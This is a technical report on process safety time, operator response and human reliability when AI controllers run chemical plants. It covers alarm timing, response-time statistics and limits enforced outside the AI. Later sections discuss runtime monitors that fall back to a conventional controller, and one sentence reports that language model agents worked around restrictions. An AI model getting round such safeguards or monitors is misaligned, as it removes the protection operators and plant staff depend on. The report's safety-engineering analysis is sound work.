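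Suppose a reactor runs at 80 °C and its alarm sounds at 90 °C. Above 130 °C the reaction runs away and nobody can stop it. Then the cooling pump fails. The water already around the reactor absorbs the heat for five minutes, after which the temperature climbs by 2 °C a minute. The operator can turn on emergency cooling, but it takes six minutes to halt the rise.

| Minutes after the pump fails | Temperature | What happens |
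|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 °C | The process safety time starts |
| 5 | 80 °C | The temperature begins to rise |
| 10 | 90 °C | The alarm sounds |
| 24 | 118 °C | Last moment at which emergency cooling still works |
| 30 | 130 °C | The reaction runs away |

The process safety time is 30 minutes, but the alarm comes 20 minutes before the runaway, and the operator has 14 of those minutes to act. A reader who mistakes the 30 minutes in a design document for the operator's response time will therefore assume more than twice the time available.

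Ed Marszal, a member of the committee that writes the standard, uses a similar reactor as an example in a January 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. He points out that minutes can pass between the pump failure and the trip point, and that the safety system cannot use that time. The committee therefore plans to base its response-time requirement on a new quantity, the "maximum equipment response time", which starts when the measured temperature reaches the trip point. Marszal expected the revision in 2026, but in February IEC (2026) was still selling the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment.

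Engineers use the same term for periods with different start and end points. The American definitions that *Time to Consequence Simulation in LNG Facility* quotes start the period at the failure, as IEC 61511 does. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts it at the trip point, because the moment of the original failure "may be indeterminate". Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a related standard, IEC 61508, which ends the period when the protective action has to be complete, not at the hazardous event.

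Dearden's reason applies even more strongly to AI. An AI that drifts towards bad settings over several hours may have no definite moment of failure, unlike a pump, but the alarm still has a time stamp.

A common rule of thumb is that the safety system should respond within half the process safety time. This doesn't correct for the wrong starting point, because half of 30 minutes is 15 and the operator has only 14. Dearden calls the rule somewhat arbitrary and shows that it amounts to assuming that equipment gets about 7% slower every year for ten years, as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. That assumption may suit a valve in dirty service, but it is unrelated to how people slow down.

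### Estimating the time

Akintoye and Harrow, whose distillation column appeared in the previous section, quote the IEC definition but then calculate from the alarm:

time from alarm to hazard = (hazard value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

For the reactor, this gives (130 − 90) ÷ 2 = 20 minutes. Engineers can estimate the rate from the flow of material or energy. If a tank with a cross-section of 10 square metres takes in 30 cubic metres an hour more than it lets out, its level rises 3 metres an hour.

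The formula assumes a steady rate, which suits a tank with straight sides much better than a reactor. Many reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the reactor's temperature rises by 2 °C a minute at 90 °C, and this rate doubles with every further 10 °C, the runaway comes less than seven minutes after the alarm instead of 20. Emergency cooling needs six minutes, so the operator has less than one minute to act.

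A straight-line estimate can also be far too pessimistic. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, describes a new heat and power plant at a British refinery. The plant sprays steam with water to cool it before sending it into older pipes, which can take no more than 280 °C. The steam normally leaves at 230 °C, and the spray water comes from a high-pressure supply and a medium-pressure one. Fluor, the engineering company that designed the plant, ran a dynamic simulation, which calculates how flows, temperatures and pressures change over time.

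| Time after the failure | High-pressure water lost | All spray water lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steam reaches 280 °C | 44 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Steam reaches 400 °C | Never (it levels off at 393 °C) | 3 min 47 s |
| Wall of the old pipe reaches 280 °C | 6 min 56 s | 5 min 6 s |

The steam never reaches 400 °C in the milder failure, and in the worse one it takes 11 times as long as the heating rate over the first 50 degrees would suggest. At that initial rate, it would get there in two and a half minutes in the milder failure and 20 seconds in the worse one. The danger comes from the metal, which takes minutes to heat up, and not from the steam. An engineer who used the steam temperature as the hazard value would have concluded that the plant left almost no time to act.

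Gould proposes a trip at 280 °C that waits five minutes before it acts, which gives the control system a chance to increase the remaining spray. The delay can avoid an unnecessary shutdown, from which the plant may need several shifts to recover. If the temperature is still high after five minutes, the safety system has 72 seconds left to act, and Gould estimates that it needs 15 to 60. This includes a lag of up to 40 seconds in the temperature sensor, which sits in a metal pocket, and the 9 to 18 seconds that an 18-inch valve takes to close. A second trip at 400 °C acts immediately, in case both water supplies fail.

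The simulation assumed no help from the control system. It kept the medium-pressure spray valve in a fixed position, partly because nobody could know the controller's settings before the plant was running. Engineers should also assume no help from an AI controller, because a simulation in which the AI responds well to every fault will overstate the time available to act when the AI itself is at fault.

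No single method of estimating the available time suits every hazard. *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications*, a paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, treats overfilling, overpressure from abnormal heating, and high temperature separately because the instruments and the behaviour of the equipment differ.

### Three alarms that came too late

Akintoye and Harrow applied the formula to a unit that recovers xylene, a raw material for plastics, and then checked and adjusted the results with a dynamic simulation. They simulated three faults:

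| | Gas compressor outlet | Column pressure | Liquid at the base of the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | Refrigerant to a condenser shut off | Vapour outlet at the top shut | Feed stopped; failed level sensor makes the outlet valve open fully |
| **Normal value** | 62 °C | 0.6 bar | 33% |
| **Alarm** | 80 °C | 0.9 bar | 20% |
| **Limit** | 120 °C | 5.3 bar | 5% |
| **Share of the change that comes before the alarm** | 31% | 6% | 46% |

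The last row, calculated from the values above it, shows how much the starting point matters on a real design. If the level fell steadily, counting from the normal value instead of the alarm value would overstate the time left after the alarm by 87%. For the column pressure, the same mistake would overstate it by only 7%.

In all three cases, the time from alarm to limit was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that Akintoye and Harrow used as the least an operator should have for a safety alarm. They took that range from an alarm guide by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. They concluded that none of the three alarms could count as a layer of protection. At the compressor, the temperature rose 40 °C in well under 20 minutes, an average of more than 2 °C a minute.

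This verdict may be a little harsh, because the alarms were at the "high high" and "low low" settings, where many plants would already trip. An earlier alarm might have given operators more time. It could not have added much for the column pressure, where only 0.3 bar separates normal running from the alarm.

The limits are also cautious. Akintoye and Harrow used the equipment's design limits because it is hard to know exactly when something will break. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) write in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that a pressure vessel should not burst until it reaches three or four times its maximum allowable pressure. (LOPA, or layer of protection analysis, is a standard way to count safeguards, and two of the three helped to invent it.) For this column, three times the 5.3 bar limit is 15.9 bar. At a steady rate, the pressure would take 3.4 times as long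 to rise from the alarm to 15.9 bar as to 5.3 bar. But seals and instruments may start to leak at around one and a half times the limit, and nobody knows what a badly maintained vessel will do. The design limit is still the sensible end point for measuring the time available, because even a leak of flammable vapour is dangerous.

The figure of 20 to 30 minutes is less certain because it comes from the 2007 edition of the guide. EEMUA revised the guide in 2013 and again in November 2024. The current fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has a section on operator response times, and a site should take its figure from there rather than from a 2016 paper.

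Other specialists accept much less. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, want the operator to have more than five minutes to deal with a problem from the control room and more than ten if it needs work in the plant. They measure from the alarm setting to the point of no return, so their figures already exclude the plant's own lag. They also list 12 safety alarms at three companies, which allowed 10 minutes for two alarms, 15 for eight and 30 for the other two. Ten of the 12 would therefore fall short of a 20-minute minimum. Either these companies rely on alarms that come too late, or a practised response to a familiar alarm needs less than 20 minutes.

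### How AI changes the sum

An AI controller can change the normal value, the rate of change and, indirectly, the alarm setting. The reactor example shows the effect of each. The last column allows for the six minutes that emergency cooling needs.

| Situation | Start of rise to alarm | Alarm to runaway | Time for the operator to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fails at 80 °C, alarm at 90 °C | 5 min | 20 min | 14 min |
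| AI runs the reactor at 88 °C, then the pump fails | 1 min | 20 min | 14 min |
| The same, with the alarm moved to 98 °C | 5 min | 16 min | 10 min |
| Wrong AI action at 80 °C, temperature rises 8 °C a minute | 1 min 15 s | 5 min | None |

An optimising controller often makes money by **running closer to the limit**. At 88 °C the reactor may produce more, and the operator still has 14 minutes after the alarm. The four minutes lost are before the alarm, when the controller might have corrected the problem or an attentive operator might have seen the temperature climbing. A harmless swing of two degrees now also sets off the alarm, so operators will soon ask for a higher alarm setting. Raising it to 98 °C would give them four minutes less to act. The site should recalculate the time before it agrees, even though the change looks routine.

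**A wrong action by the AI** can leave the operator much less time than a pump failure. Suppose the AI closes the cooling valve and increases the feed, and the temperature rises by 8 °C a minute instead of 2. It then rises 40 degrees in five minutes instead of 20. Emergency cooling takes six minutes, so the operator would have to turn it on a minute before the alarm sounded. A site that had analysed only the pump failure would still have 14 minutes on record as the time available to the operator.

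Existing practice partly addresses this. Gould's list of failures to consider includes a malfunction that drives a control valve fully open or shut, and EEMUA's glossary entry *Process Safety Time* says the safety system should be quick enough "under worst case conditions". In Akintoye and Harrow's third fault, a failed sensor causes a controller to empty the column just when the feed has stopped.

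With AI, more valves can go wrong together. If 13 separate controllers each run one valve, they will hardly ever all fail in the most dangerous direction at once. At Kawasaki, a single AI moves 13 valves, and one bad input or badly learned response could move several of them the wrong way in the same step. In the steam plant, an AI that controlled both sprays could shut both, and the steam would pass 280 °C in about six seconds instead of 44. Engineers should therefore analyse both ordinary disturbances and the worst credible action, which is the most dangerous thing the AI could do within externally enforced limits.

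Thirteen valves, each fully open or fully shut, give 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, which one computer could simulate in under six days at a minute each. This search could still miss the worst case, since a half-open valve or a particular sequence of moves may be worse than any of these combinations. A cruder calculation, which assumes the greatest possible heat input and the least possible cooling, can put an upper bound on the rate without any search.

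Under such assumptions, hardly any alarm in a fast process may leave enough time, and then the site can't count on the operator. In slower processes, the time left depends on how far and how fast the AI is allowed to move each valve. If an external limit kept the reactor's heating rate to 3 °C a minute, the alarm would come about 13 minutes before the runaway, and the operator would have seven of those minutes. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Yokkaichi because the limits there are not public.

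Emergency cooling may also take longer than six minutes, because that estimate holds only if nothing works against the operator. If the AI is still adding feed, or has already used up the ordinary cooling while masking a slow fault, the temperature will take longer to start falling, and it may not fall at all until somebody switches the AI off. Engineers should measure or simulate the plant's response time with the AI in its worst state, and subtract that from the time available.

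### When nothing sounds

For an unmeasured condition there is no alarm value to put into the formula. The time starts to run when the condition begins, and the operator can use only what is left after the first cue:

time available = time from onset to hazard − time until the first cue − time the plant needs to respond

At Buncefield, the tank overflowed 2 hours and 32 minutes after the gauge stuck, but staff who relied on alarms had no time to act.

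At Texas City, the estimate of how long operators had to act depends heavily on the choice of cue. The tower overflowed 33 minutes after the pressure jump that first made the crew react, but 184 minutes after the 10:10 flow readings that could have revealed the excess. Both figures include the time the tower needed to drain. An estimate based on the flow readings would have wrongly suggested ample time, because the crew was in no position to compare them. The estimate has to start from a cue that operators at the site will notice.

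Sometimes a problem is noticed only when a field operator walks past it. If operators make their rounds every four hours, Bridges and colleagues count at least four hours for detection. A leak that becomes dangerous in three hours would then leave no time to act, however quickly the operator could respond.

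## How long does an operator need, and how likely is that to be enough?

When an alarm does sound, engineers can work out from temperatures and flow rates how much time operators have to respond. It is harder to estimate how much time they need, because two crews can take very different times to handle the same fault, and the same crew may be slower after a year of watching an AI run the process.

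### What takes up the time

Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a defined task under defined conditions. One such method, IDHEAS-ECA, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2022, lists what takes up an operator's time: detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and confirming that the action worked. An estimate can easily omit steps such as walking to an instrument, waiting for a trend to become clear, or getting a decision authorised.

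The table applies these stages to the failed cooling pump from the previous section. The minutes are assumptions.

| Stage | Conventional control | Minutes | What an AI controller may add | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Notice the alarm, check a second thermometer | 1 | Turn back from other work | 2 |
| Understanding | Find that the cooling water has stopped | 3 | Work out whether the plant or the AI is at fault, and which valves the AI has moved | 6 |
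| Deciding | Choose emergency cooling | 1 | Decide whether to stop the AI | 2 |
| Acting | Turn on emergency cooling | 1 | Switch off the AI and take over its valves | 2 |
| Confirming | Check that the water is flowing | 2 | Nothing | 2 |
| **Total** | | **8** | | **14** |

An AI could also shorten some stages. One AI's advice did so in the easier formaldehyde upsets, but that AI was working properly and never controlled a valve. Phoning for permission to stop the AI, as some operators did at Yokkaichi, could easily take longer than the one extra minute in the deciding stage.

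NRC also counts the plant's own response as part of the time required. If the crew has to bring a reactor down to a certain temperature, the time required includes the cooling itself, which usually takes much longer than starting it. The previous section subtracted the plant's response from the time available instead. Either method works if the engineer counts the response exactly once. The calculations below follow the previous section, so the time required covers only what people do.

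### Where published times come from

| Time | What it covers | How it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 63 to 276 seconds | Group averages in the two easier formaldehyde upsets, from the fault to the first valve action | Simulator experiment, mostly with students |
| 2 minutes | Airline pilots deciding what to do after losing all engine power | Accident investigation |
| 10 minutes | An operator dealing with one high-priority alarm | Inferred from an alarm guide |
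| 18 minutes | Texas City crew, from the sudden rise in pressure to the first liquid leaving the tower | Accident investigation |

*Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) reports that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. The paper derives this figure from EEMUA's alarm guide, which it cites as saying that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes. But that is a limit on workload, not a measurement of response time. An operator who deals with each alarm in three minutes and spends the other seven running the plant would fit it equally well.

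The two-minute figure comes from the US Airways flight that landed on the Hudson River after hitting a flock of birds. Johnsen and Park regard it as an exceptional minimum because the pilots had long experience and an excellent cockpit layout. They also cite the one to three minutes that ship radar takes to identify a collision risk, but this doesn't measure how long a person takes. They advise assessing whether operators have enough time, typically two to ten minutes, and not blaming those who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation. That is fair to operators, but a plant can't use a range this wide to judge whether 20 minutes is enough for a particular fault.

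At Texas City, the crew spent most of the 18 minutes working out what was wrong, because they first blamed overheating. Someone who already knew the tower was full could have opened the outlet valve at once.

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) identifies a shortage of quantitative research on human error outside the nuclear industry. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from nuclear control rooms, where crews and procedures may differ from those at a chemical plant.

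### Fixed rules

A site can use a fixed rule instead of estimating response times. If an alarm leaves the operator less than a set number of minutes, the site doesn't count on the operator to respond and relies on another safeguard. Ten minutes is a common choice in the process industries, although the specialists in the previous section used anything from five to 30.

Nuclear designers use a standard, now called *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, to decide whether to leave an action to an operator or automate it. According to the catalogue of GlobalSpec, an engineering information company, the 2019 edition also gives methods for calculating, validating and tracking action times, so a plant has to keep checking those times.

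Longer limits can be as ambiguous as short ones. In January 2008, a reviewer of draft NRC guidance on manual actions asked, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" The reviewer wanted to know whether the 30 minutes began at the event or when the operator could detect it, and had the same question about a 15-minute limit. In the reactor example, those two moments are ten minutes apart.

Even with a clear starting point, a fixed rule depends on somebody being at the console, the alarm being easy to find among any others, and the response being short and familiar. Ten minutes may be more than enough to start a standby pump but far too short for an operator who has to work out why an AI has moved 13 valves.

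### How an alarm flood adds to the response

HSE's investigation of the 1994 Milford Haven refinery explosion found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the blast. That is an average of one every 2.4 seconds. If reading and acknowledging each alarm took five seconds, and the operators divided the alarms evenly with no overlap, they would have needed about eleven and a half minutes to get through them all, without acting on any.

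A flood like this delays detection first, because operators have other alarms to read before they reach the important one. If 60 unread alarms are ahead of it and each takes five seconds to read, nobody reads it for five minutes. Priorities and colours help people find it sooner, but the other alarms still distract them, as they did in the formaldehyde experiment.

Other problems at Milford Haven affected the later stages. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control screens gave no overview of the process, which made the situation harder to understand. The wrong valve position on the screen could also have sent the crew looking for the fault elsewhere. The refinery then tried to keep the unit running when it should have shut it down.

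Alarm systems remain a problem. Johnsen and Park cite an audit in 2021 and 2022 in which Norway's petroleum safety regulator criticized all but one installation.

### The chance of being late

Suppose operators have 20 minutes after an alarm in which action still works, and they take an average of 16.8 minutes to respond. More than a quarter of responses could still be late, even though the average is about three minutes under the limit. Most crews take a broadly similar time over a task, but a few take far longer, and the average doesn't show this. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that a single estimate can mask the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions.

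NRC recommends using a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long tail of slow responses, in which the logarithms of the times follow an ordinary bell curve. Researchers at the laboratory had compared four types of curve with nuclear operators' completion times, and the lognormal fitted best. It is defined by the median, which half of all responses are faster than, and the log standard deviation, which measures the spread. With a median of 8 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.6, about two-thirds of responses take between 4.4 and 14.6 minutes, and one in 20 takes more than 21.5 minutes.

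The chance of being late is

1 − Φ[ln(time available ÷ median) ÷ log standard deviation]

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For the two totals in the first table, with 20 minutes available:

- **Median of 8 minutes:** ln(20 ÷ 8) ÷ 0.6 = 1.53, so about 6% of responses are late.
- **Median of 14 minutes:** ln(20 ÷ 14) ÷ 0.6 = 0.59, so about 28% are late.

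The extra six minutes more than quadruple the chance of being late, even though a typical operator still finishes with six minutes to spare.

The same formula can be used to estimate how much some earlier mistakes raise the chance of a late response. The reactor's alarm comes 20 minutes before the runaway, but the operator can use only 14 of those minutes. With a median response of 8 minutes, the chance of being late is then about 18% instead of 6%. If all 20 minutes are usable but the operator takes five minutes to reach the alarm because 60 others are ahead of it, the chance is about 15%. A ten-minute rule works well for a task with a median of 3 minutes, since only about 2% of responses are late, but about 35% are late for a task with a median of 8 minutes.

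All these results assume a log standard deviation of 0.6. The NRC suggests 0.28, based on actions inside nuclear control rooms, but warns that this may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in the plant. In the first upset of the formaldehyde experiment, people with AI advice took 107 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 131 seconds. If their times were lognormal, the log standard deviation was much larger, at about 0.96.

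| Log standard deviation | Late, median 8 minutes | Late, median 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (nuclear control rooms) | 0.05% | 10% |
| 0.6 (assumed here) | 6% | 28% |
| 0.96 (formaldehyde plant with AI advice) | 17% | 35% |

For the faster response, the choice of spread changes the answer by a factor of more than 300. The formaldehyde figure of 0.96 comes mostly from students, so it is probably too high for trained operators. But 0.28 may be too low for people who have not controlled the plant for months, because some will have kept their skills much better than others. Measuring only the typical response time at a site will not show how much its operators vary.

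The time available also varies. NRC works through a case in which crews take a median of 20 minutes to respond and have a median of 30 minutes available. If both times vary, the chance of responding too late is 0.29%. If the analyst treats the 30 minutes as exact, the chance falls to 0.013%. With a different probability distribution for the time available, it rises to 2.5%. The result can therefore change almost 200-fold depending on how the analyst models the time available.

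The effect is smaller when response times already vary a lot. Suppose the 20 minutes in the first example is only a median, and the true figure lies between about 12 and 33 minutes nine times out of ten. The chance of being late then rises from 6% to 9%.

### What a timed drill can prove

A drill is the obvious way to check a response time, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to decide how much evidence a drill provides. After problems with a fire-barrier material in the early 1990s, some US nuclear plants relied on operators to take action by hand instead of replacing the material. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that this broke the rules unless the NRC had approved the actions. In 2007 it published criteria for judging such actions in NUREG-1852.

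Under the criteria in NUREG-1852, a timed demonstration shows that an action is feasible. To show that it is also reliable, the plant has to allow extra time for slower crews, faulty instruments, conditions that a drill can't reproduce, such as smoke, and recovery from a first mistake. The distinction between feasible and reliable applies just as well to taking over from an AI, although NUREG-1852 covers work outside the control room during a fire and doesn't calculate probabilities.

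It also matters because most sites have few crews to test. Suppose five crews each do the drill once. If 6% of responses are late, all five will pass about 72% of the time. If 28% are late, all five will still pass one time in five.

Crews usually know that a drill is coming, and a drill can't recreate several uneventful months of AI control, so drills tend to make the detecting stage look quicker than it is. Ainscough-Gates (2024), in *The Importance of Alarms for Functional Safety*, a talk for an industry group, divides the response to an alarm into sensor, alert, reaction and solution time, then adds "buffer time" with a question mark. NUREG-1852 is a good argument for including buffer time.

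### The chance of getting it wrong

An operator with plenty of time can still misread the situation or choose the wrong action. IDHEAS-ECA calculates this chance separately and combines it with the chance of being late:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − chance of error) × (1 − chance of being late)

To estimate the chance of error, an analyst divides the response into its critical tasks. For each one, the analyst considers failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. The starting figure depends on how familiar the situation is, how reliable the information is and how complex the task is. Seventeen other conditions, including training, fatigue and time pressure, can then raise it. Each has a weight (w), and the weights combine by addition:

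chance of error = starting figure × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …]

For example, with a starting figure of 1% and weights of 3 for time pressure and 2 for poor training, the chance of error is 1% × (1 + 2 + 1) = 4%. The analyst can reduce this result if the crew is likely to catch its own mistake, but only if there would be a cue, somebody to notice it and enough time left to correct the mistake.

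Time pressure should be considered when estimating the chance of a mistake, because NRC assumes a normal working pace when it estimates the chance of being late. A crew that hurries may finish in time but make more mistakes, so cutting the time available can increase both chances.

Wen gives a typical error rate of 1% for a trained person who is not under stress. Combined with the chance of responding too late, the total chance of failure is about 7% for a median response of 8 minutes and 28% for 14 minutes. If the alarm on the distillation column in the first section left 20 minutes, the safety instrumented system would have to act about once every 157 years with the faster response and once every 40 years with the slower one. A site could measure the response times behind these figures, whereas the earlier rate of one missed alarm in two was a guess.

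The 1% figure is probably too low for an operator taking over from an AI in an unfamiliar situation. NUREG-1852 warns that people are more likely to miss a change in equipment, such as an indicator light switching from "open" to "closed", when no alarm or other strong signal draws attention to it. If an AI returns a valve to manual control without an alarm, the operator could easily miss the change.

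### How much credit can a site take?

A site's risk assessment needs a single figure for how much an alarm and the operator's response reduce the risk. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sorts alarms that protect against major accidents into two classes. An alarm that reduces the risk by a factor of up to ten is a "low integrity" function. If the site claims a larger reduction, the alarm counts as a safety instrumented system and must meet IEC 61511, the standard for such systems. In both classes, the function includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator and whatever the operator uses to act, such as a valve.

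The guidance does not give a reliability figure for the operator. HSE leaves that to specialists because human reliability methods need expertise and are easy to get wrong. In practice, many analysts use a standard value. Wen's list of typical figures gives a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm, which is a tenfold risk reduction regardless of the alarm or how long the response takes.

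The calculation gives very different results for different response times. The last column below assumes that the equipment never fails.

| Median response | Chance of being late | Late or wrong (1% error) | Largest possible risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1% | 2% | 49 |
| 8 minutes | 6% | 7% | 14 |
| 14 minutes | 28% | 28% | 3.5 |

With a median of 8 minutes, a factor of ten is barely achievable, and only if the sensor, alarm and valve together fail no more than about 3% of the time. An error rate of 4% instead of 1% would use up that margin. With a median of 14 minutes, a site that claimed the standard factor of ten would overstate its protection nearly threefold. This could happen with the same alarm if the site handed control to an AI and operators became slower to take over.

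On these assumptions, operators cannot achieve a factor of 100, which HSE's older guidance treats as the best anyone can hope for, even when half of all responses take less than five minutes. With the nuclear figure for spread and the same five-minute median, timing would hardly matter, and the 1% error rate would be the limit. The figures support Ainscough-Gates's advice that sites use alarms sparingly as part of a safety instrumented system and remove the need for a person to act wherever possible. Even so, as Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) points out, IEC 61511 requires engineers to include the operator's role when they design, analyse and validate a safety system.

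### Do existing methods still work with AI?

Most modern methods of human reliability analysis start from what the person has to do, and Bye argues that this approach still works when AI controls the process. He thinks the person's role matters more than how engineers built the technology. He answers "maybe not" to the question of whether AI brings kinds of failure that other automation doesn't.

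IDHEAS-ECA supports his case. The NRC describes it as technology neutral and intends it for any engineering system in which people have a role. Its list of conditions already includes unfamiliar situations, weak training and control systems whose workings are hard for staff to see. An analyst could use these to describe an operator who hasn't adjusted a valve for a year and can't tell why the AI has just moved one.

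That description is hard to quantify. NRC built its error rates from data available in July 2019, two and a half years before the first long test at Yokkaichi, and filled gaps with interpolation and engineering judgement. For some conditions, such as poor teamwork, it had evidence of harm but no error rates, so the staff assigned a weight of 1.1 or 1.2 until better data arrived. An analyst could do the same for months of watching an AI, but the method would not reveal the mistake if the true weight were 5.

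Wen objects instead that researchers usually study AI failures and human errors separately, when they should analyse them together. Wen counts ordinary controllers, alarms and automatic trips as AI, but the argument is especially relevant to learned controllers, which are most likely to go wrong in conditions outside their training data. Those conditions may well be new to the operator too. Suppose operators fail to deal with 10% of familiar faults and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If half of the AI's failures happen in unfamiliar conditions, operators will fail to deal with 30% of the AI's failures, three times the rate a site would expect from its experience with familiar faults.

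So Bye is probably right that the field doesn't need a new method, but the existing ones need data from people working with AI. NRC could add such data to its database of human error, which it plans to update as more data become available. NRC says the database has 27 tables, including two for estimating the spread of response times.

A site can start before then by collecting times from simulators and plant records and asking operators how long the fastest and slowest crews would take, as IDHEAS-ECA suggests. For an AI controller, the most useful times would come from operators who had watched it for months and then had to deal with a fault in the AI. Until someone measures how those operators perform, a site that uses 0.1 for an operator taking over from an AI is relying on a figure from people who did a different job.

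## What can be designed so that operators keep up, or need not?

A site that doesn't know how quickly its operators would take over from an AI can design the plant to depend less on their speed. Automatic trips, fallback controllers and limits on the AI can remove the need for a quick response. Where the plant still needs a person, better warnings, displays and practice can help, but these require more from the people on shift.

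### Limiting what the AI can do

The simplest measure is to limit where the AI can set a valve or how fast it can move one, and to enforce that limit outside the AI. The reactor from the earlier sections runs at 80 °C with its cooling valve 40% open. Its alarm sounds at 90 °C, the reaction runs away above 130 °C, and emergency cooling needs six minutes to work. Suppose the AI closes the cooling valve by mistake, and each percentage point it closes adds 0.1 °C a minute to the heating rate.

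| Limit on the AI | Mistake to alarm | Alarm to runaway | Time for the operator to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (valve shuts at once) | 2.5 min | 10 min | 4 min |
| Valve moves at most 2 points a minute | 10 min | 12.5 min | 6.5 min |
| Valve stays at least 30% open | 10 min | 40 min | 34 min |
| Both | 12.5 min | 40 min | 34 min |

The speed limit mostly adds time before the alarm, when nobody knows that anything is wrong, and the valve is still closing when the alarm sounds. The position limit works much better because it caps the heating rate at 1 °C a minute. If operators take a median of 8 minutes to respond, with the spread assumed in the previous section, about 88% of responses come too late with no limit, 64% with the speed limit and 1% with the position limit.

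A fixed limit on a valve's position also has drawbacks. During start-up, the reactor may need almost no cooling, so engineers have to set different limits for different phases of operation. Separate limits on each valve still allow dangerous combinations, such as too much fuel vapour for the amount of air, unless engineers limit the ratio as well.

Slow drift is harder to stop. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, warns that a series of small set point changes, each plausible by itself, can use up a plant's safety margin. Koelemij, a cyber-physical risk consultant, is mainly worried about an attacker manipulating the AI, but an optimiser that nobody has tampered with could do the same. A cap on the total change since an engineer last reviewed the settings would catch this drift, but a limit on the speed of change would not.

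Koelemij also argues that an AI should be unable to change trip settings or shutdown logic, or to bypass a safeguard. It could still read the safety instrumented system's measurements. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in October 2026 that language model agents had worked around restrictions, which is a good reason to keep safeguards where an AI cannot change or bypass them.

### Can a plant safely use an AI that is not itself safe?

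Bye argues that engineers can allow for operators who may not intervene in time by limiting the AI to a few inputs and outputs, testing it for that use and keeping a separate safety system as a backup.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), two of his colleagues at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, extend this argument in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. They say that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for a safety-critical system, and that the most capable AI is the hardest to assure by other means. Requiring the AI itself to be safe would therefore rule out much of what makes it useful. They would leave safety to a conventional system and use the AI to improve performance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, also put using AI safely ahead of making the AI itself safe.

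Winther and Fredriksen's design keeps the plant's old controller and adds a monitor. In every cycle of the control loop, the monitor checks the plant's state and selects either the AI or the old controller to move the valves in the next cycle. A separate safety function protects the plant if both the monitor and the old controller fail. In the reactor, the monitor might switch to the old controller at 85 °C, and the safety function might start emergency cooling at 100 °C.

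The monitor could instead check each valve movement before it happens, but it would then reject any move its rules didn't allow, even one better than a conventional controller's. Watching the plant gives the AI more freedom. Since the design assumes nothing about how the AI works, Winther and Fredriksen say the AI could even keep learning while it runs.

The argument is sound when the safety function is independent and covers the hazard, but an AI can make both conditions harder to meet. Suppose the AI, the monitor and the old controller share a thermometer that sticks at 80 °C. The monitor would not switch to the old controller, and switching would not help because the old controller would use the same faulty reading. Only a trip with its own thermometer would respond. Winther and Fredriksen require this independence and accept that a site would have to document more of it. Even separate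 instruments can fail together, for example if a technician calibrates both from the same outdated data sheet. Bye asks whether AI will bring common-cause failures that nobody thinks about now.

Winther and Fredriksen consider **frequent trips** a reliability problem, because the plant stops safely. But safety systems sometimes fail, so using them more often also raises the risk of an accident. In the first section's calculation, the column's safety instrumented system has to act about once every 114 years. If it fails one time in 100, an accident follows about once every 11,400 years. An AI that made ten times as many dangerous errors as the old controller would cut this interval to about 1,140 years, unless the monitor caught nine in ten of them. The monitor therefore matters for safety even when there is a separate trip. Each trip also leads to a restart, and the Texas City explosion happened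 during a restart.

Some hazards have no trip. If no sensor measures the hottest tube in a furnace, neither the monitor nor the safety function can react when it overheats. Running equipment slightly too hot for months may weaken it without crossing a trip setting. A trip may also be too slow for what an AI can do. When the reactor heats up by 2 °C a minute, emergency cooling has to start by 118 °C. If the AI closes the cooling valve and raises the feed, and the temperature rises by 8 °C a minute, the cooling has to start by 82 °C, only two degrees above normal. A trip set that low would keep stopping the plant for no reason, so the site has to limit what the AI can do to make the trip usable.

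Winther and Fredriksen also consider plants with no separate safety function. There, the site must show that the monitor will switch to the old controller in time, that the old controller can recover the plant from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with it. They think this can work if the process changes slowly enough. It would not work for the tower at Yokkaichi, because conventional control could not run that tower before the AI was installed.

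### What pressing "off" does

The plant keeps running when an operator switches off the AI. Feed still enters the reactor, the reaction still gives off heat, and something has to set the cooling valve. Depending on the design, the valve stays where it was, a conventional controller takes over, or the operator has to move it manually. An emergency shutdown is a separate command, and the control screen should make it hard to confuse with switching off the AI.

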